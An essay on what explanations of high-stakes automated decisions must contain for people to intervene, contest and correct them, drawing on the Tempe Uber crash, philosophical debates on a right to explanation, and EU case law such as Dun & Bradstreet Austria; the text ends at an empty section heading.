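# What explanations of high-stakes automated decisions must contain so that people can intervene, contest and correct

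## Who acts on an explanation, and what they need to know

Software now makes, or largely determines, many decisions that can seriously affect a person's safety, health, income or rights. An explanation of such a high-stakes automated decision is an account of why the software produced its output. Explainable artificial intelligence, the research field that develops methods for giving these explanations, goes back to the expert systems of the 1980s and revived in the 2010s. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of social science research on explanation, Miller (2017) complained that most researchers in the field relied on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation. It is more secure to start from what the person who has to act on the explanation needs.

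Two invented cases show how much these people's needs differ. In one, a driving system is steering a car toward a pedestrian it has not detected. No warning sounds, because the software represents the lane as empty. In the other, a hospital model puts a patient's risk of pneumonia at 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. The hospital has set the alert threshold at 0.50, so an alert appears on a clinician's screen.

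A model, in this setting, is a mathematical rule that turns inputs into an output. Developers usually train the model, which means adjusting the rule until its outputs fit a large set of past examples. Each piece of information the model uses is an input feature, such as the patient's temperature or blood oxygen level. A threshold is a cut-off that determines whether the model's output leads to an action. The model computed the score of 0.80, but people chose the threshold of 0.50. A hospital with a threshold of 0.85 would get no alert for the same patient. An unwarranted alert can therefore come from a wrong entry in the record, a fault in the model or a badly chosen threshold, and each needs a different repair.

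### Three acts

To intervene is to stop, override or take over from a system before its decision has its full effect. The overseer is the person who intervenes, such as a driver, a remote operator or a clinician, and can change the outcome of the current case.

The time to intervene can be very short. On 18 March 2018 a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Unlike the system in the invented case, Uber's software did detect something, 5.6 seconds before impact and a little over 100 metres away. It labelled her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the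 label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back braking for one second, as its designers had intended, and sounded an alert with 0.2 seconds left, in which a car at 40 miles per hour travels less than four metres.

A clinician reviewing a pneumonia alert normally has longer, until treatment starts or the patient goes home. But desk work can also be rushed. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer.

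Contesting means demanding that someone review or reverse a decision already made, on the grounds that it is wrong or unfair. The person who contests is either the decision subject, meaning the person the decision is about, or someone acting for them. The patient may object to a treatment that followed the alert, and the injured pedestrian or her family can dispute the company's account of the crash. They must act within the time the complaint or appeal procedure allows. They cannot change the outcome themselves, so they have to persuade a reviewer who can.

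Correcting means repairing whatever caused the error, whether that is the record, the single output or the system itself. Hospital staff can fix a wrong entry, but a model's developers have to fix a fault in the model, often with a regulator checking their work. A repair to the system changes every later decision, and it can fail. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, the robotaxi company Waymo described a defect that let its cars stop for a school bus and then drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo said it had completed the software remedy by 17 November 2025. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that most of the incidents that led the regulator to open a new investigation in November 2026 happened after that date.

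| Act | Person | Time available | Question to be answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervene, on the road | Driver or remote operator | Seconds, or a fraction of one | Is the system missing something, and what must I do now? |
| Intervene, in the hospital | Clinician | Until treatment starts or the patient leaves | Does this output fit this patient? |
| Contest | Decision subject or a representative, before a reviewer | As long as the procedure allows | What did the decision rest on, and which part of that is false or unfair? |
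| Correct | Record keeper or developer, sometimes under a regulator | Often no fixed limit, but errors recur until the repair works | What caused the error, and where else will the same cause operate? |

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines the scope of oversight in much the same way, as intervening while the system runs, reversing faulty decisions, and adjusting parameters to improve results. It assigns all three tasks to the person in charge of oversight. In practice, different people often do this work, and the decision subject, who has the most reason to look for an error, usually has the least access to the system.

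### Readable models, and explanations after the fact

Interpretable models need no separate explanation because a person can read how they work, as with a short list of rules or a points score. If a hospital gave one point each for fever, fast breathing and low blood oxygen and raised an alert at two points, a nurse could recompute any alert by hand. Many modern models are neural networks, whose output depends on sometimes millions of numerical weights, and reading those weights gives a person no usable explanation. Developers of such models turn to post hoc explanations, in which a second procedure approximates the model's working after the fact. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, judged that explanations built into a model will generally be more accurate than these approximations, though they expected some approximations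 to be valuable.

An approximate explanation can be dangerous because it may convince people without being true. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished two properties that much of the earlier literature had conflated. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce plausible sentences, but they may not match anything in the model. To illustrate the harm, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes that explanation for the model's real grounds.

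Amann and colleagues describe a model that researchers at Mount Sinai hospital built to identify high-risk patients from X-ray images. It worked very well there, but its performance collapsed when they tried it elsewhere. The model had learned to detect traces of the X-ray machine that the hospital used for its intensive-care patients. A plausible explanation of its output would have pointed to the lungs, so anyone who contested the output on that basis would have argued about the wrong thing, and a developer would have had no reason to check the machine.

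Faithfulness is hard to check. Asking people whether an explanation seems right does not test it because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, people who could judge that would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users are also weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had no connection with how the model worked.

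Researchers can test the claims in an explanation. If an explanation attributes the 0.80 mainly to low blood oxygen, removing that input should lower the number. If the number does not change, the explanation is doubtful. Such tests rest on assumptions, in this case that inputs contribute independently of one another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem, because different tests can give different results across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg had already urged researchers to stop looking for perfectly faithful explanations and to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. They also argued that when developers advertise a model as interpretable by design, that claim needs to be verified.

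### Why this and not that

Even a faithful explanation can answer the wrong question. People seldom want all the causes of an event. According to Miller, they ask why one thing (the fact) happened instead of another they had expected (the foil). Philosophers call the answer a contrastive explanation. In Miller's example, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave it shut, but not why she opened it instead of switching on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either choice equally well.

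A clinician may ask at least three contrastive questions about the pneumonia alert: why the system raised an alert for this patient instead of none, why it flagged this patient instead of the one in the next bed, and why it did so tonight instead of this morning. The answers may be entirely different. For example, the system may have flagged the patient mainly because of a long-standing lung condition, but done so tonight because of a new oxygen reading.

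A contrastive answer needs only the difference between fact and foil, so it can be much shorter than a full list of causes. But people often leave the foil unsaid, and the designer of an explanation has to ask for it or guess. Defaulting to "why an alert as opposed to no alert?" does not help much, because, according to an argument by the philosopher Peter Lipton that Miller relays, a full answer to that question again requires all the causes.

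Philosophers disagree about whether all explanations are contrastive. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller also discusses, hold that some questions have no foil, since a person who is merely curious may want the whole chain of causes. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that another philosopher, Ruben, doubts that explanations are inevitably contrastive and thinks traditional theories could account for them even if they were. The dispute matters little for intervening and contesting, since both start from an outcome that someone thinks should have been different. An engineer who has to correct a system is closer to Van Bouwel and Weber's curious questioner. Knowing what would have reversed one alert is useful, but a lasting repair may require tracing the causes back to the training data.

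### Explanations, other information and justifications

Much of what people need to know about an automated decision does not explain it. They may need an instruction, such as a takeover request, which is a driving system's signal for the driver to take control. They may also need facts about a model's past performance, such as its error rate, or about procedure, such as the address of an appeals office. Each of these may be more useful to its recipient than an account of what caused the decision, especially when there are two seconds to act.

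A justification, as Miller uses the word following earlier work, is an account of why a decision is good, and it need not describe how the system reached that decision. A clinician could justify treating the patient by pointing to symptoms that the model never received as inputs. A clinical trial, for example, can justify using a system as a whole, but even excellent trial evidence may not explain any single output. Amann and colleagues compare this with laboratory tests, which doctors use knowing the chemical reactions involved but unable to explain the result for an individual sample. For clinical software, Amann and colleagues therefore distinguish explaining how the system reaches conclusions in general from explaining which features mattered for one prediction, and they think riskier uses will regularly require the second kind of explanation. A patient who contests an alert also needs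 the second kind, because a hospital's reply that the model is accurate overall, even if true, does not address a complaint about one alert.

### The conditions for effective oversight

European law requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems but does not specify what makes an overseer effective. Sterz and colleagues took the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and from this they derived four conditions that an effective overseer must meet.

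Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that ranks university applicants it may be enough that staff can disregard the ranking and report problems to the supplier. Overseers have no causal power if the stop button does not work or everyone at their workplace ignores them. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, especially the risk and an action that would reduce it. Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it through. Overseers lack it if they are exhausted, or if watching a fleet of automated cars is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Fitting intentions are the will to do the job properly. As a counterexample, Sterz and colleagues describe a racist who oversees an admissions system and uses the override against applicants it ranks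 highly.

All four conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting. An explanation can supply only epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues reviewed sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight. They linked the understandability of the system, their heading for explainable AI, to epistemic access alone, but expected training to help with all four conditions. An explanation of an output provides only part of epistemic access, which also includes knowing what the controls do and what will follow from using them. In the invented driving case, a perfectly faithful explanation would be that the car is keeping its speed because the software has registered no obstacle, which helps the driver only if they can also see the pedestrian.

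The Tempe crash illustrates the other conditions. The operator had causal power for most of the approach, because braking, steering or accelerating would have disengaged the system at once. But she was looking down toward her phone until about one second before impact, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or lessen it. She did not meet the condition of self-control, or perhaps that of fitting intentions, and she would not have read a display that explained the software's changing labels. By the time the alert sounded, she had also lost causal power.

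The conditions also affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment involving a drone crash in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object for a related reason to the phrase "human in the loop", which blurs the difference between receiving information and having control. They would ask what the people involved can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect. The International Business Times reports that a Waymo car stopped behind a school bus in Austin received assistance from a human operator in Michigan, then drove on past the bus's extended stop arms.

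Causal power, which Sterz and colleagues discussed for overseers, matters just as much to people who contest decisions. The patient may learn exactly which wrong entry in the record raised the risk to 0.80, but the decision will not change unless someone with authority over it agrees to review it.

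## Why people may be owed an explanation, and what that demands of it

Suppose the patient asks why the pneumonia model gave a score of 0.80, and the hospital replies that it has no duty to say. Philosophers disagree about whether refusing would wrong the patient. Those who think the patient would be wronged give several reasons, and an explanation that satisfies one of these reasons may not satisfy another.

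### Duties to the person the decision is about

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) gives the best-known argument for a right to explanation. It uses the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's idea that a right limits what decision-makers may do at their own discretion. Because such a limit is a burden, it must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and be no more burdensome than people could reasonably be asked to accept.

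The interest in this case is informed self-advocacy, which Vredenburgh divides into three abilities: having a say in what the rules are, planning one's actions to meet them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. These abilities matter most in institutions that people cannot avoid and where some have authority over others, such as the criminal justice system. Vredenburgh argues that such institutions are fair and legitimate only if the people subject to them can advocate for themselves, which they cannot do if they have to guess at the rules.

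Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that evidence of unfairness, even if it is easier to provide, is often not enough to replace an explanation. Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied in 2012 and 2013 for several low-skill jobs for which he was qualified, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint with the US agency responsible. Most applicants without a lawyer in the family would not have known what to make of the score. They would have needed the employer's reasons for thinking that the test was relevant to the job.

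Vredenburgh concludes from this that people who want to hold a decision-maker to account, or to comment on a proposed rule, need the rule and the main reasons for it. People who want to plan need the rule and general facts about causes, such as what tends to make borrowers repay. Neither kind of explanation includes the computation behind a single output. Vredenburgh's example is an Australian system, widely called Robodebt, that sent debt notices to people on welfare. The software spread a person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights of the year. Someone who earned their whole year's income of 26,000 dollars in six months of seasonal work would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including the thirteen without pay. Once campaigners had made the method public, people could correct mistaken notices without learning anything more about how the system had handled their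 own case.

That works when the rule is at fault, but it would not help the pneumonia patient if the rule were sound and someone had typed in the wrong oxygen reading. Vredenburgh would also give people free experts and advocates, like the Indiana caseworkers who used to tell welfare claimants which document or signature was missing. A missing signature is a fact about one case, though, so informed self-advocacy seems to require more detail about individual decisions than Vredenburgh's emphasis on rules suggests.

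Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, report Dishaw's (2025) view that justifying an algorithmic decision means giving the reasons for that particular decision. On this view, a hospital that had published its validation study and its policy on thresholds would still have to tell a patient the reasons for a particular alert. Huang and Grote disagree, and use "justification" only for defending a model's use as a whole.

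In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Behrends, Basl and Grant (2025) argue that decision-makers owe decision subjects duties of consideration, whatever those people could do with an explanation. These duties concern both the handling of evidence and practical judgement. On evidence, the paper discusses accuracy, ignoring available evidence and using morally inadmissible evidence. If a clinician acts on the score of 0.80 without being able to tell whether the model took a long-standing lung condition into account, that may breach the duty even if the score is right and the patient never asks. An explanation that serves this duty has to show the clinician, before the decision, which evidence the system used and which it left out. Behrends and colleagues treat such breaches as a weighty consideration against opaque systems, but they don't argue that this amounts to a ban.

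### Duties to the public, and responsibility for harm

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues from political power, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Power over other people is in tension with their freedom, their equality and their collective self-government. Those who govern must therefore follow proper procedures and have the authority to govern.
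2. In a democracy the governed confer that authority. They can do so, and can withdraw it, only if they are able to find out whether those in power meet these standards.
3. They cannot find this out unless the powerful can explain how they reach decisions and who makes them.

The powerful therefore have a duty to explain, chiefly to the political community and only partly to the person subject to the decision. To defend the second step, Lazar imagines a town that secretly picks 100 litter constables at random and keeps no record of them. When one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some litter, the passer-by cannot check the constable's authority. Lazar argues that the town has therefore given the constables no authority.

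This argument requires explanations to contain more than Vredenburgh's does. The public needs to know which rules the software applied, what data its developers trained it on, and whether it treated like cases alike. The public also needs to know whether a trivial change in the input, or a different model that performed equally well, would have reversed the result. Explanations must also include an audit trail showing who shaped the decision and who authorised them, because agencies often leave the design to contractors who have no authority to adapt the law. Lazar does not ask for the model's internal mathematics. Officials do not have to explain every decision as they make it, but they must be able to do so on demand, in terms that a reasonably competent citizen could follow.

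The alert threshold of 0.50 is the sort of value judgement that Lazar wants disclosed, because setting it means weighing missed pneumonia against needless treatment. The argument fits the driving case less well, because Lazar defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms by which an institution works, and software that steers a car doesn't obviously do that.

Meaningful human control, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed in 2018, fits driving better. Its tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to respond to the human reasons that bear on the situation. Its tracing condition requires that an outcome can be traced to at least one person, among those who design or operate the system, who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for its effects. A car that drives on toward an undetected pedestrian fails the tracking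 condition, because a person in the lane is a reason to brake and the car does not respond to it. An explanation cannot correct that failure. In the Tempe crash, tracing might lead to the people who decided that the software should hold back braking for one second, but only if they understood what the delay could do.

In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) tested tracking experimentally. They gave a model that takes in images and text a scene of a car stuck behind a cyclist on a road with double solid lines, and asked it whether to overtake. They compared its decisions with and without explicit human reasons, such as safety, in its instructions, and varied circumstances such as the time to collision with oncoming traffic and how long the car had waited. Including the reasons moved the model's decisions closer to what experts recommended, but the model responded to some circumstances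 more than to others. Evidence of tracking therefore comes from behaviour across many situations, and an account of one decision cannot replace it.

An explanation has a more direct role in responsibility. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that closing a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody can properly be held responsible, often takes a human who is directly responsible for the decision. People are responsible only for what they understand well enough, so that person must have access to an explanation of the system's recommendation, preferably one that gives reasons. The argument is persuasive for a clinician with time to read, but it makes an explanation necessary for responsibility, not sufficient. An overseer who lacks causal power or self-control is not responsible even with an explanation.

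### Objections to a right, and replies

London (2019) argues that accuracy matters more than explanation in medicine. Many clinical recommendations rest on strong evidence even though nobody can explain well why they work, so it would be misguided to demand explanations only from software. Lazar illustrates the intuition with a choice between a treatment that doctors can explain and one that they can't but that trials have shown to work better, and most patients would choose the second.

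Lazar replies that the same reasoning would excuse a wise and kindly dictator. The medical example is also convincing because of conditions that other uses of software often lack: trials can measure the results, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and both want the same thing. When a judge detains a defendant because of a predicted risk, nobody can check what that defendant would have done if released. London's point is strong on whether the hospital may use the pneumonia model at all, but weaker on a single alert, which trial evidence may not explain. Accurate software also does not guarantee accurate decisions by the hospital, since clinicians who cannot recognise the model's mistakes will act on them.

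Zerilli and colleagues (2019) worried that critics of software apply a double standard. They argued that people do not really know why they decide as they do and often rationalise afterwards, yet we accept such explanations from judges and doctors. Lazar answers that institutions can explain their decisions without knowing what was in anyone's mind. They can state the procedure, the evidence, the recorded rationale and the official's authority, and a company could give the same kind of account of its software. Vredenburgh, whose argument covers opaque bureaucracies as well as algorithms, would hold algorithms to a standard at least as high as the human one because explaining them takes fewer resources. Scale is another reason for strictness because, as Lazar points out, one vendor's design choice can affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions. Still, Lazar's reply sets the same standard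 for people and software partly by lowering it, since a hospital could describe its procedures in full without helping the patient understand the 0.80.

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, accepts that explanations would promote fairness and autonomy but doubts that automated systems can supply them. An explanation has to identify a difference maker, a factor without which the decision would have gone the other way, at the level of detail the inquirer needs. If a bank refuses a mortgage because of the applicant's short loan history, the applicant cannot judge whether that is fair without knowing why loan history counts. It may indicate responsible borrowing, or it may only correlate with wealth. Taylor sees three obstacles. Developers may be unable to extract difference makers from complex systems. When people need reasons, a machine has none to give, any more than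 a cloud has reasons for raining. And a right to explanation would subject banks, hospitals and other institutions to far more scrutiny than human bank managers faced. Taylor therefore recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes.

On the first obstacle, Huang and Grote cite work showing that statements about which input changes would have changed the output can, under certain conditions, identify difference makers. On the second, the people who chose the model's inputs and target had reasons, even if the software has none. Taylor allows for such reasons by proxy but notes that companies usually hide them. A defender of explanation can answer that a duty to explain would end this secrecy. Outcomes reveal some things better than explanations can, especially discrimination, and Vredenburgh too would let a suspicious statistical pattern in hiring trigger a duty to explain. But statistics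 offer little to an individual who has received a wrong decision, and Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect individual autonomy.

The person who receives an explanation may be unable to use it, even if it is a good one. Grote and Paulo (2025), as summarised by Huang and Grote, argue that reading algorithmic explanations correctly takes statistical literacy and knowledge of the field, which we cannot presume lay people have. Vredenburgh's free experts are one answer. Lazar's is that elected representatives can receive some explanations on the public's behalf, in a secure setting if necessary. This would also deal with cases where publishing an algorithm's workings would help people to game it. Both answers require time to consult someone, which a driver does not have.

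Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, deny that there is such a right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. Among other versions, they reject a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision and a right grounded in public reason, the idea that the state must justify its power in terms that all citizens could reasonably accept. MINT, a research group with which both are affiliated, summarises their view in *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* (2025) as that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, though explanations sometimes serve important functions. On feasibility, Vredenburgh can point to laws on credit and employment that already require decision-makers to give reasons. The objection about poor targeting is harder to dismiss, and Vredenburgh concedes part of it. An explanation of why the state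 refused a benefit is useless without an appeals process. When there are very few ways to get something people need, creating more may do more good than explaining the existing ones.

Cordasco and colleagues argue that self-advocacy alone cannot ground a general right to explanation. To support self-advocacy, an explanation must be reliable and verifiable by outsiders. They argue that meeting both demands makes decisions less accurate in open-ended settings, where decision-makers have to discover the criteria as they go. They conclude that where people do have a claim to a full explanation, it comes from legality, fairness or trust. This objection would seem to affect hiring for an unusual job more than welfare payments, where the criteria are fixed in advance.

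### Four requirements

None of these critics gives decision-makers permission to mislead. Even if the hospital had no duty to explain the alert, it would wrong the patient by choosing to explain it and doing so deceptively. The arguments on both sides support four requirements for an explanation on which someone is going to act:

1. It is true about what produced the decision.
2. Its recipient can understand it and use it.
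3. The decision-maker has not selected it to serve its own interests.
4. Its quality does not depend on the recipient's social group.

Truth matters to self-advocacy because, as Vredenburgh notes, people who rely on a false explanation may change their behaviour without getting any closer to their goals, or may fail to hold anyone to account. The second requirement varies with the recipient and the task. Lazar's reasonably competent citizen can spend an evening studying an explanation, but a driver who has to act quickly could not use one that takes that long to understand.

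The third requirement is necessary because a decision can have more than one true explanation. The patient's score might have stayed below 0.50 if the oxygen reading had been higher, or if the record had not contained a wrong entry about an earlier illness. Both explanations could be true, but a hospital worried about a lawsuit would prefer to mention only the oxygen. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this kind of self-serving selection "explanation hacking".

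Outright deception is also possible. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, describes fairwashing, in which a company builds a substitute model that looks fair to an auditor who relies on explanations. Researchers have also manipulated SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for scoring how much each input contributed, so that they conceal discrimination. The first requirement already forbids fairwashed explanations because they are false, but it allows hacked explanations that are entirely true.

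Popoola and Sheppard define the fourth requirement formally. Let E be the explanation, x the features relevant to the task, and a and b two social groups. Explanations are fair if P(E | x, a) = P(E | x, b) for every x. This means that people who are alike in all relevant respects have the same chance of receiving any given explanation, whichever group they belong to. As evidence that practice can fall short of this, they cite a 2020 study that found systematically worse explanations for demographic minorities. Meeting the definition would not be enough, because two groups can receive equally good explanations and still differ in their ability to understand and act on them. According to Popoola and Sheppard, no existing metric measures that difference.

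### Where the requirements conflict

Making an explanation simpler often makes it less accurate. One common technique replaces an unreadable model with a simpler one that has explicit rules, and checks how often the two give the same output on new cases. Suppose they agree on 95 patients out of 100. For the other five, the simple rules misdescribe the decision, and unusual cases like these may well be the ones that people dispute. Even for the 95, matching outputs do not prove that the two models based them on the same factors.

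Vredenburgh handles this conflict differently depending on what is at stake. The right to explanation prohibits an opaque procedure when an important decision imposes a harm or concerns an entitlement and people have no opportunity to understand how to comply with the rules. When the decision distributes benefits, a more abstract explanation may be enough, provided it leaves people equally well placed to compete. The pneumonia alert doesn't fit either case neatly, because a wrong alert can do harm but patients don't plan their conduct around the alert criteria. A hospital could reduce the conflict by giving the patient a short explanation, disclosing that it is simplified and how often it fails, and letting an expert acting for the patient examine the full model.

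Truth can also conflict with equality. Popoola and Sheppard imagine two loan applicants who differ only in their social group. The model approves both, but it penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more for income. Truthful explanations of the two approvals would differ, which would violate the formula. Matching explanations would satisfy it but hide the bias, so in this case the developers have to fix the model rather than the explanations.

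Simple explanations are also open to explanation hacking, because every short explanation leaves something out, and whoever decides what to omit can do so in their own favour. One safeguard is to let the recipient choose the question. Huang and Grote propose letting decision subjects test a limited number of their own what-if cases on the model. But a driver with two seconds to react cannot ask anything, so the manufacturer has to decide in advance what the display will show, and someone outside the company would have to check that choice.

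## What the law requires an explanation to say

Several laws already require some decision-makers to give explanations, whether or not people have a general moral right to them. A lender may owe an explanation to an applicant it has refused. The developer of a medical model may owe a different explanation to the hospital that buys the model, and none to the patient.

### Decisions that no human makes

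The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has the widest reach. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Tighter conditions apply to health data. Under Article 15(1)(h), the person can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decision's likely consequences.

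In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, about a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 22 can cover a company that sells scores and leaves the decision to its customers, despite the word "solely". According to Górski's summary in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (2026), the article applies if the decision-maker "draws strongly" on the score to establish, carry out or end a contract. The agency must then provide the explanation, which is sensible, since it knows how it calculated the score.

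It is less clear whether the pneumonia alert falls under Article 22. A clinician who examines the patient and then decides has made a human decision, but one who starts treatment whenever the alert appears has arguably left the decision to the model. SCHUFA was about contracts and does not settle the point.

Even an excellent explanation doesn't make a decision lawful if no human is involved and no exception applies. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber 824,990,000 euros over decisions about its drivers between 2018 and 2022 (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). Software deactivated drivers' accounts temporarily when it flagged possible fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently when the ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while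 they were locked out. The French regulator, CNIL, had received the original complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Its *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the breach to a complete absence of human intervention.

The AP also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions. But its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said the main fault was the lack of prior human review: "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being" (quoted in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, 2026). In draft guidance from 2025, the AP had argued that a human reviewer needs real authority to overrule the software, a condition that Sterz and colleagues call causal power.

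Uber has appealed. The company says it never automated permanent deactivations and that low ratings led to only 126 deactivations in Europe in 2021, according to a Reuters story carried by Euronext. The law may also change, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. PPC Land notes that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under that text.

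### The refused phone contract

In the leading case on what an explanation must contain, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a phone contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment to the customer, known in court papers as CK. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her anything more. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in calculating her score. In 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that she could not understand her score from this, and that the agency had at the very least failed to give adequate reasons why it could not explain the score further.

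That decision became final, but the City of Vienna refused to enforce it. The city held that the agency had done enough, although the agency had disclosed nothing further. CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked an expert what exactly the agency had to hand over. The expert listed:

- the personal data about CK that went into each factor
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the agency had assigned to her for each factor
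- the intervals within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted CK to have a list of the scores the agency had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that all this was true. She had good reason to check, because the agency had sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, yet the profiling behind the refusal rated her unable to pay 10 euros a month.

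The Vienna court referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation. The main purpose of this right is to let them express their view and contest the decision. The agency had to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to CK's data so that she could understand which of her data it had used. The explanation also had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step was sufficient. The complexity of the calculation did not excuse the agency from explaining it. If the real profiling had produced a different result from the one the agency sent her, the agency had to explain the difference.

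The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement, at least for decisions that Article 22 covers, so a plausible story about how credit agencies usually work would not be enough. The Court did not adopt the expert's list, but suggested that the Vienna court could accept a simpler explanation that told CK to what extent a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This suggestion comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations, which state what changes to the inputs would have changed the decision, but it only permits the national court to accept them. It also leaves room for explanation hacking, because the agency chooses which variation to mention.

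The Court treated the accuracy of the data separately from the logic of the decision. People can check the data through their general right of access, which applies whether or not a human made the decision. This right would help the pneumonia patient more than anything in Article 22. A patient in the EU can ask the hospital for the oxygen reading in their record, discover that someone typed it wrongly, and have it corrected without learning how the model works.

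The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal such a secret, or other people's data, must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the person may see. The company would presumably have to submit the expert's list of other people's scores in the same way. CK therefore cannot count on verifying the explanation herself and depends on an authority to do it for her.

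### How much detail about one case

Before this ruling, courts disagreed about whether an explanation must cover the individual decision. Górski reports that an Amsterdam appeal court required companies to disclose only the weights that apply across all cases, and that Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar position. An adviser to the EU court had recommended also including the reasons for the particular result. General weights may not explain an individual decision, since a model can give income half the weight on average and still refuse one applicant mainly because of their credit history. The Court's language about applying principles to a person's data "with a view to obtaining a specific result" favours the individual explanation. In November 2025 a German administrative court ordered Schufa to explain individual score calculations.

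The AP also takes this side in draft guidance from April 2026, described in PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026). Organisations must always have a general explanation available. When someone asks about their own case, the organisation has a month to reply, or up to three if the matter is complex. The reply must explain in ordinary language which personal data served as factors, the essential elements of the algorithm, such as the weights and intermediate steps, and how the data are connected to the outcome. The AP rejects "You scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1" as a reason for refusing a loan, but would accept a statement that the amount requested had the greatest effect.

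A Finnish case in the draft shows why individual reasons matter. Software refused a man a loan, and when he asked for an explanation, he learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. He might have learned from general information about the lender's criteria that sex and language counted, but not that either had determined the outcome of his application.

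In its most demanding passage, the AP says organisations must determine, before using an opaque model, whether they will be able to explain its decisions at all. A model is opaque when no available technique can connect its inputs and outputs well enough. Following this requirement would rule out some models for fully automated decisions. The AP planned to publish the final guidance later in 2026, according to its workshop notice, CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*.

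### Overseers and borrowers

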